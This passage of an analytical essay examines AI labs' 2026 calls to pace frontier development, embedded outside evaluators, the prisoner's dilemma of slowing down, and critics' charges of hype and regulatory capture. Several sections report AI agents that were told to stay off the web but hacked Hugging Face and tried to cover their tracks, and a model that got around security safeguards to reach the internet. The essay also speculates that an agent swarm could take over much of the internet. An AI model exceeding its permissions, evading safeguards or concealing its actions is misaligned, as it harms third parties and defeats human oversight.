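3. Those companies want the same engineers, so they take more interest in X. Amodei says this happens almost every time, once a few candidates have spoken up. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.
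4. Anthropic publishes its safety methods, which lets rivals adopt them without having to invent them.
5. It also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, so the public and governments know what to ask for. Once several companies follow a practice, a law requiring it becomes easier to pass.

The growth promise is part of this mechanism. Anthropic has to sell powerful models to be worth copying, because few companies would imitate a careful lab that went bankrupt.

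The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own account. A more public example is the practice of letting outside evaluators work inside a lab, which Amodei committed Anthropic to on 12 September. Altman replied in a post the same day that it was "a great idea, and we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). By mid-October, Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. At the end of November, Amodei asked Congress to make the practice compulsory.

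One lab's promise had become a proposal for federal law in under three months. But Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and a serious security incident that summer had frightened the whole industry. That incident may have mattered more than Anthropic's example.

Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead to serve its mission. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

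Mowshowitz uses that concession against him, arguing that if Anthropic could improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, being first would give it some extra influence but also speed up the race. Rivals copy the racing as well as the safety practices, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He likes the hiring effect, but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise X whether or not they care about it, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

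Google and Meta researchers' response to GPT-3 partly supports Mowshowitz's side of this argument. The clearest gains from the Race to the Top are more recent, and it's too early to know how much they have improved safety.

### From racing to pacing

In June, Amodei compared political institutions to a talking tree that needs a whole day to say hello, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By September, he wanted AI to slow down.

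Amodei still thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from.

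Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. The first was that since about the summer of 2026, AI had been helping to build better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

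His plan has three steps, and Anthropic can take only one of them alone:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders lasting access, much like an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess its models and training methods. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
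2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. This depends on rivals, and also on governments, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to verify that both sides keep them. This depends mostly on the United States and China.

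None of this amounts to a halt, which Amodei still calls "infeasible and undesirable". But he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well.

### Letting outsiders in

The case for embedded evaluators rests on the labs' control over their own safety reports. However long these reports get, Amodei wrote in September, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. A lab can't publish everything, because some details would help attackers or competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic therefore proposed to show outsiders the private evidence and let them publish their conclusions.

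The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six of its employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was much of the reason. The finding is uncomfortable for a company that says it wants to slow down, and the public learned of it from METR.

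The report also showed how much control Anthropic had kept. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of what it was based on.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by SE Gyges, argues that it isn't, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at the labs, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Banks, by contrast, can't dismiss their supervisors. A law requiring embedded evaluators, which Amodei now supports, would address Anthropic's power to withdraw authority, but not METR's size or social ties. Until such a law passes, METR can tell the public that something is wrong at Anthropic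 but can't make the company stop.

### What six weeks are worth

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest part of training. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

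*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. It was moving more than 100 people into safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic took all these steps on its own, so it can reverse them without anyone else's agreement.

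Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland reported that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, showed the training delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

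Both assessments can be right, because Amodei was describing how much the delay might hurt Anthropic in a close race, while Lifland was estimating how much later the danger would arrive. Lifland's estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while the big training run is on hold.

The waiting period looks more useful on this model. It targets the feedback loop itself, by keeping each new model out of the work of building the next one for a while. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland gives these median delays, with wide uncertainty around all of them:

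| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures count only time. If the staff who changed jobs use the six weeks to make the next model much harder to steal, the delay will be worth more than three days. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is happening, or even whether the delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause.

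Investors didn't seem worried about the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so one day's rise is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that shareholders will punish any sign of restraint.

### OpenAI's version

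OpenAI's leaders also came to support pacing in 2026. Over the summer, Altman said the industry might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models the same month, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI therefore slowed down before Anthropic did, though it did so in response to this incident.

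On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but proposed two principles for the whole industry. The industry should limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and labs should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

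They go further than Amodei in arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If that is true, a Race to the Top between careful builders could still end badly, and the labs would need to agree on a ceiling.

The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, because a limit that companies can raise whenever they feel more confident may never stop them. It would be a real limit if an outside body had to approve each increase.

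### Google DeepMind's version

Hassabis had already proposed such a body in July, when he called for an American standards organisation modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates Wall Street brokers under government oversight. The labs would fund the organisation, which would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). His plan relies less than Amodei's on one good company setting an example. When Amodei's first essay appeared, Hassabis said its details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

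Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that capabilities must not get ahead of safety, in an interview summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, gave an example of competition doing harm. They were worried that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed less of its reasoning in a form people could follow, and warned that commercial pressure could weaken the incentive to fix this. They thought regulation could help, and that companies could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent.

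DeepMind makes both promises too. Its new institute studies both safety and how to give everyone a stake in AI-driven growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). James Manyika, one of the institute's leaders, said the only race Google wanted to join was the race to get the technology right. But on 29 November, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, a day before Amodei asked Congress to limit that process.

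### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

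This table illustrates it with two companies, A and B, that each choose to slow down or to race. The first number in each cell is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. So A should race, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down.

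Executives say that they would slow down if others did, but in the table, a company whose rival slowed down would do better by racing. The executives' statement makes sense only if winning the race is less attractive than it looks, perhaps because the winner would be left with an AI that it couldn't control. If the 4s were 2s, each company would prefer to slow down as long as the other did too. The companies would still have to trust each other, because one that slowed down while its rival secretly raced would still get 0.

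The remedy depends on which version is closer to true. If the companies would rather slow down together, embedded evaluators might be enough, because they could confirm that nobody was cheating. If each company would still exploit a rival's restraint, it also needs a reason not to. In the original table, a 2-point penalty for racing would be enough, because slowing down would then be the better choice whatever the other company did. Amodei seems unwilling to rely on trust alone, since he wants the government to be able to block the release, and even the training or internal use, of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

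A deal between American companies would still leave out China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, but he says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Without a longer lead or an agreement with China, the companies might not finish that work before Chinese models caught up, even if every American lab kept its word.

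Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead by tightening export controls on advanced chips, which Mowshowitz also supports. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any likely American lead, so it would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly only if negotiations failed.

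### Are these promises or just talk?

Critics reply that a company gives up nothing by calling for a slowdown that depends on everyone else. When Altman said that AI needed limits, Landymore (2026) joked in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, "If only there was someone who could do something ..." Some campaigners think companies keep these calls vague on purpose, so that they can sound cautious to worried voters and ambitious to investors without promising anything to either.

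The policy analyst Anton Leicht prefers pacing to a pause, but complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows what that means". He points out that saying you favour pacing is much easier than defending any particular way of doing it, because every available method has flaws.

Some of the vagueness has an honest reason. Someone who expects AI to go well with sensible precautions would want the world to be able to pause in an emergency, but would not want to pause now. Asking for that option without using it is consistent with what Amodei and Altman say they believe.

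Still, a company can hardly break a promise to slow down if others do, because it can always say that the others didn't. A better test is whether the company helps to bring about that condition. Independent audits would help rivals trust each other enough to slow down. Anthropic has let evaluators in, and Amodei has asked for federal rules that states could exceed. OpenAI promised to let evaluators in too, but the New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

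## Two rival accounts of the warnings: a business strategy, or a costly mistake

Some critics are not surprised by the lobbying that Bores describes. They think the companies' warnings about AI have attracted investment and led to lenient rules, so the promises have not backfired. Other critics, many of them investors and conservatives, agree that the companies have hurt themselves but blame only the warnings. In their view, promising growth was good business, and the industry would be in less trouble if its leaders had kept quiet about extinction.

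### Danger as a selling point

The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, argued that OpenAI could call its product dangerous without worrying about losing customers, because it was selling "the fearsome power that your service promises".

Critics call this kind of talk "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The journalist Joseph Bernstein similarly argued that people who feared that political ads on Facebook had decided elections were unintentionally telling every other advertiser that Facebook's ads worked.

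In AI, the companies' own staff supply the criticism. The British socialist writer Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their product could end the human race are also saying that it deserves unprecedented investment. He thinks the fear rests on a confusion about goals. Researchers may say a language model wants to stay switched on because this helps them predict its behaviour, but in his view the model has no more inner purpose than a thermostat. He argues that people who predict doom treat the want as a real cause of the model's behaviour, one that could give rise to further goals.

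The danger doesn't depend on whether Seymour is right about goals. Leigh Phillips answered the criti-hype argument a day later in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), pointing to the OpenAI agents that had explicit instructions to stay off the web but hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack whether or not the agents "really" wanted anything. Phillips adds that, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf, a danger can be real even when people have raised false alarms about it.

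Critics can more easily document how much money AI companies raise than show that their warnings helped raise it. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* describes Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI as a "pitch deck". In the article's account, calling AI the most consequential technology in history excites investors, calling Anthropic the responsible company sets it apart from its rivals, and citing the threat from China makes the next funding round feel patriotic. Seventeen days after Amodei published the essay, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

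Seventeen days is little time for an essay to bring in $30 billion, and investors had a simpler reason to invest, which was Anthropic's expected growth. Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that by August the company's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. Anyone who expected even half that growth in February had enough reason to invest without the essay's warnings of catastrophe.

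Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes a more careful version of this argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He thinks a warning can be honest and still work as advertising, "intentional or not", because someone who hears that AI could wipe out civilisation will assume it can also handle work emails. But his own research is awkward for this argument. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. When companies pay for advertising, they show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. If danger sold AI to ordinary customers, some of those commercials should have mentioned it.

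Perhaps the warnings are meant for an audience other than the public. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* offers a similar explanation for why executives keep telling the public that AI will take people's jobs: they are pitching to investors, governments and the people who buy software for companies.

### Distant risks and voluntary rules

In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that new scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly, and other industries copied them. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies instead talk up future dangers to make present ones, such as discrimination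 and deepfakes, look small, and then claim that only they can control the technology.

Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. In 2021, the European Commission's list of AI risks did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement that Altman and Amodei had signed, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. This sequence fits his theory, but it doesn't show that fear of extinction made anyone more lenient about deepfakes, and the EU passed the Act anyway. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan. He thinks the executives more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

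AI companies still use the tobacco industry's argument that the science is unsettled. In 2023, OpenAI called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent". A year later, Amodei wrote about a proposed California safety law that the science's early stage "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), an academic paper on how protective technologies can also protect companies from the law, includes both quotations.

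Yew and Judge define anti-regulatory AI as "the deployment of ostensibly protective technologies that simultaneously shapes the terms of regulatory oversight". They take two mechanisms from a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu:

- *Avoidance* lowers the cost of a law that already exists, for instance by moving an activity outside its reach. The designers of file-sharing networks such as Napster tried this with copyright. End-to-end encryption can do it for a messaging company, which saves money on government demands for messages because it can't read them. Its users still get more privacy.
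- *Change* influences future laws. Wu was thinking mainly of lobbying. Yew and Judge add open models, safety evaluations and alignment techniques.

Their account of evaluations is the most relevant here, because evaluations underlie the labs' responsible scaling policies. It describes a loop:

1. A company promises that if tests find a dangerous capability, it will add safeguards.
2. It calls the tests rigorous, so that outsiders will rely on the promise.
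3. It also calls the science of testing immature, so that legislators will wait and support more research.
4. The research gives the tests more authority, which strengthens the case for relying on the company's promise.

Alignment methods can have a similar effect. A European Parliament document stated that Constitutional AI "ensures" that a model follows its written principles, as if the method could replace human oversight. Yew and Judge also worry that automatic supervision hides the people whose labour the models depend on, and makes it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

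The clearest case cited of a company getting what it wanted is Google's request that the EU exclude open-source software from the AI Act. The final law exempted much of it. But Google's argument was about innovation, so the case shows that companies lobby well without showing that they gain from frightening people.

Yew and Judge say that the technologies may work as advertised. They examine what a safety measure does for a company, whatever the company's motives. Almost any measure that worked would weaken the case for a law, so that effect alone is not evidence of bad faith.

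The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, looks instead at how the companies behaved. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a modest California safety bill that would have required the largest AI companies to document and review their most advanced models. Much of the industry fought it. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Meanwhile, the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States developed many of their standards with the industry.

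SB 1047 counts against the theory that the warnings distract regulators. The bill addressed the same catastrophes the companies had warned about, and they had to work hard to stop it. The episode better fits a simpler charge, that most of the companies were happy to discuss the danger as long as nobody wrote binding rules about it.

### Do the leaders mean it?

Some critics think the warnings are lies. According to Phillips, Seymour wrote on X in September that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game". A few days later, he wrote in Jacobin that he did not doubt the good faith of insiders such as Coxon and Hubinger.

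The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders are sincere. Amodei was discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he was already worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

Alexander also points to people with no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

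Most heads of the largest technology companies have played down the risk of extinction, though they should have talked it up if doing so were good for business. In 2023, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, but "The Intelligence Age", which he wrote after OpenAI had become very valuable, does not mention extinction.

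This evidence is less decisive than it looks. Microsoft and Amazon sell many other things, whereas a young company with enormous costs and one kind of product may need a more exciting story. Altman's change of tone also fits a cynical explanation, in which he used fear to attract researchers and money, then dropped it when he had both. That explanation fits Amodei less well, because his fears predate any company he could have wanted to promote.

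Warnings can be sincere and still be profitable or wrong. Karpf says that the insiders' belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls the extinction story something the industry has imposed on everyone else. Neither Serazio's argument nor Yew and Judge's requires anyone to be lying. Alexander's evidence refutes the idea of a plot, at least in Amodei's case, but whether the warnings are profitable depends on their effects.

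### The same charge from the right

In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

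Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one firm in it, shapes the rules for its own benefit. People on the left make the charge too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. On the left, AI Now fears rules so weak that every large company can accept them, while Sacks fears rules so strict that only the richest companies can comply.

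In *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Eric Miller explains how strict rules could help Anthropic. Mandatory safety tests would cost more than small firms could afford, and would threaten open models. Complicated compliance rules would favor a company with a large legal staff over a ten-person start-up. Miller compares this to drug companies designing the approval process for generic versions of their own drugs. He also counts Amodei's support for limits on chip exports as part of the scheme, but complains that those limits have encouraged China to build up its own chip industry. That may make the limits bad policy, but it does little to show that they benefit Anthropic.

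In August 2026, Amodei replied to the capture charge on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. These limits mostly address the complaint about the ten-person start-up, but they do less for a well-funded rival that gives its models away. A company can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded, so a safety test before release is a greater burden for open models. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, but whether they do would depend on the details.

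Jon Decker makes a different complaint in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), written after the government had placed export controls on Anthropic's models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. He quotes a Trump administration official who called the people at Anthropic "politically naive" and told Politico that "you can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay away. This is the clearest example so far of an official taking a company's warnings at face value.

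Decker accuses Anthropic both of scheming for its own benefit and of "hitting itself". Both charges can be true only if the company tried to capture its regulators and failed. Anthropic lobbied for rules and ended up unable to export its own product, which suggests that any such attempt had little success.

Some investors worry more about public opinion than about capture. Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts, that Amodei was fuelling the public's dislike of AI, and he wanted Amodei to present AI more positively. This dislike has contributed to opposition to data centres around the country. Amodei replied that warnings were not the main cause of the dislike. He called the problem "a crisis of trust" and said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

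Amodei blames the growth promise, and Baker blames the safety warnings. Amodei's explanation is convenient for him because it excuses his own warnings, but he had to make an embarrassing admission to offer it. His explanation also resembles the idea that people are experiencing AI's downsides before its benefits.

### The advice to stop warning

OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, gave the industry similar advice in April 2026, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible," he told the San Francisco Standard, adding that such ideas have consequences. He thought AI companies needed to explain much better why AI would be good for people and their families.

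Gizmodo found this hard to accept from the company whose chief executive had spent years talking about the end of the world, and concluded that AI executives had "painted themselves into a corner". OpenAI's calm tone didn't last long either. By September, its chief scientist was writing that the labs could not responsibly keep scaling at full speed. The advice may have come too late, because a company that has already warned of extinction will seem to be hiding something if it suddenly talks only about better medicine.

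Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. In June, in *Dear AI Companies*, he told the labs to stop "doom trolling". By September, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he was calling for outside intervention, though he still didn't believe the warnings. His "last straw" was hearing Anthropic employees imply that they would risk a catastrophe to pursue their vision, which convinced him that they were "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". So a warning can create demand for regulation even among people who think it is nonsense, if it makes the company look unfit to be in charge.

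Sacks took a harder line that month, telling CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). When Amodei and Altman called for pacing, he said that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do, instead of government approval of each model.

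Asking companies to act on their own warnings is reasonable. But liability is a weak deterrent against the disasters Amodei describes, since no company could pay for one and there might be nobody left to sue. Liability works better for smaller harms that a court can trace to one product.

### Gary Marcus's own goal

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, also thinks the warnings backfired, but he wants more work on AI safety. He directs much of his criticism at campaigners outside the companies. He argues that they wanted to slow AI down but sped it up by insisting that AGI was only a few years away. Their warnings gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

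Marcus uses this to explain Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Officials who had heard that AI was the hinge of history were never going to let a private company decide how the military could use it. When Anthropic held to its limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned on the company, and Altman signed what Marcus calls a weak contract full of loopholes. In his account, the warnings made the companies rich but reduced their independence. The people who gave the warnings wanted neither result.

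Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" responsible for Hegseth's aggression, and his doubts about the technology look weaker now. In the summer of 2025, he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted on their own. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. If the models really are that powerful, a defence department has reason to want control of them even without hype.

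### Would regulation, or silence, have been worse?

People who regret the warnings usually assume the resulting rules will badly damage the industry. Sacks calls the agency Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. He predicts that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead.

Kahn replies that plenty of industries do well under safety rules. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's joke that anyone selling sandwiches in San Francisco faces more rules than the frontier labs do, though California's recent law on frontier AI has made this less true. The city has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Large chains probably find those rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but the public is still better off with them. Kahn also points out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated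 content are already stricter than America's.

The restaurant comparison is a good reply to the claim that regulation always kills competition. It is a weaker reply to Sacks's complaint about queues, because a restaurant doesn't need a government test before it adds a dish to the menu. Approving each new model would be more like approving new drugs, which can take years. Amodei wrote in August that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and he and his critics could settle quite a lot by arguing about particular rules, since a two-week test that applied to five companies would be very different from the DMV.

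Staying silent about risks also has drawbacks for AI companies. Clark argued in his 2025 essay that people would accept AI only if companies were open about what they were building and listened to people's fears, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. If a company hides a serious risk, the public will eventually learn about the risk and the deception at the same time.

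Tobacco is a counterexample to this argument, since cigarette executives benefited for a long time from casting doubt on the evidence. But AI companies would find it harder to keep a secret. Their researchers change jobs often, and some resign in public, as Coxon did. Other companies notice when a model attacks them. If Anthropic had spent 2026 assuring everyone that its models were harmless, Coxon's resignation would have damaged it far more.

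A company could also take a middle course by reporting what its models did in tests, and what went wrong, without having senior staff announce their personal odds of human extinction. This would give regulators better evidence and Newport less cause for alarm. It would not satisfy Baker or Lehane, because a plain report that a model had hacked another company might frighten people more than any essay.

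### What each account predicts

Both accounts make claims about money, opinion and law that evidence can test.

| | If the warnings pay | If the warnings were a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | Labs that warn loudly raise more than equally successful labs that don't. | Warnings bring in no extra money, and local opposition makes data centres slower and more expensive to build. |
| **Polls** | People who hear the warnings think AI is more powerful, trust the labs that gave them, and worry less about present harms. | People who hear the warnings trust the labs less, even when the labs have kept their commitments. |
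| **Rules** | Governments choose voluntary standards, or strict rules that mainly hurt the labs' rivals. | Governments restrict the labs that gave the warnings, and officials quote the warnings to justify it. |

Funding is the hardest of these to interpret because Anthropic has warned more than most companies and raised enormous sums, but its sales would have attracted investors anyway. A fair test would compare labs with similar revenue and different messages, but there are too few frontier labs to do that well. Polls are more useful if they include a question about why people distrust AI, since someone who fears unemployment and someone who fears extinction may give the same answer to a general question.

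The record on rules is mixed. The voluntary standards of 2023 and the defeat of SB 1047 fit the first account, and the official's remark about export controls fits the second. In early December 2026, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's latest proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That reception is a poor result for a strategy of regulatory capture, but it also suggests that the warnings have not frightened Congress into doing what he asks.

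Each account may be right about a different period. While the models were weak, officials could hear a warning as a boast, and it did the companies little harm. Once models had started breaking into other companies' systems, the same warnings became a reason to act. If so, new restrictions should tend to follow incidents, with the old warnings quoted in support, and a frightening speech should change very little when there has been no recent incident.

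## Does the growth promise force speed, and has the growth arrived?

The growth promise attracted investors, whether or not the labs' warnings did too. People have bought shares in AI labs, and cloud companies have built data centres for them, because they expect AI to earn far more than it does now. If taking that money makes a lab unable to slow down, the promise of growth undermines the promise of safety. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 gave outsiders a way to check this, because the company had to publish a prospectus (Form S-1 in the United States) describing its finances and risks.

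### How a lab pays for its computers

A frontier lab needs more computing capacity than its sales can pay for, so it raises much of the money from investors betting on later sales. It can sell shares, which it never has to repay. Anthropic (2026) sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79 billion before fees. Existing holders also sold shares, which brought the offering to a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

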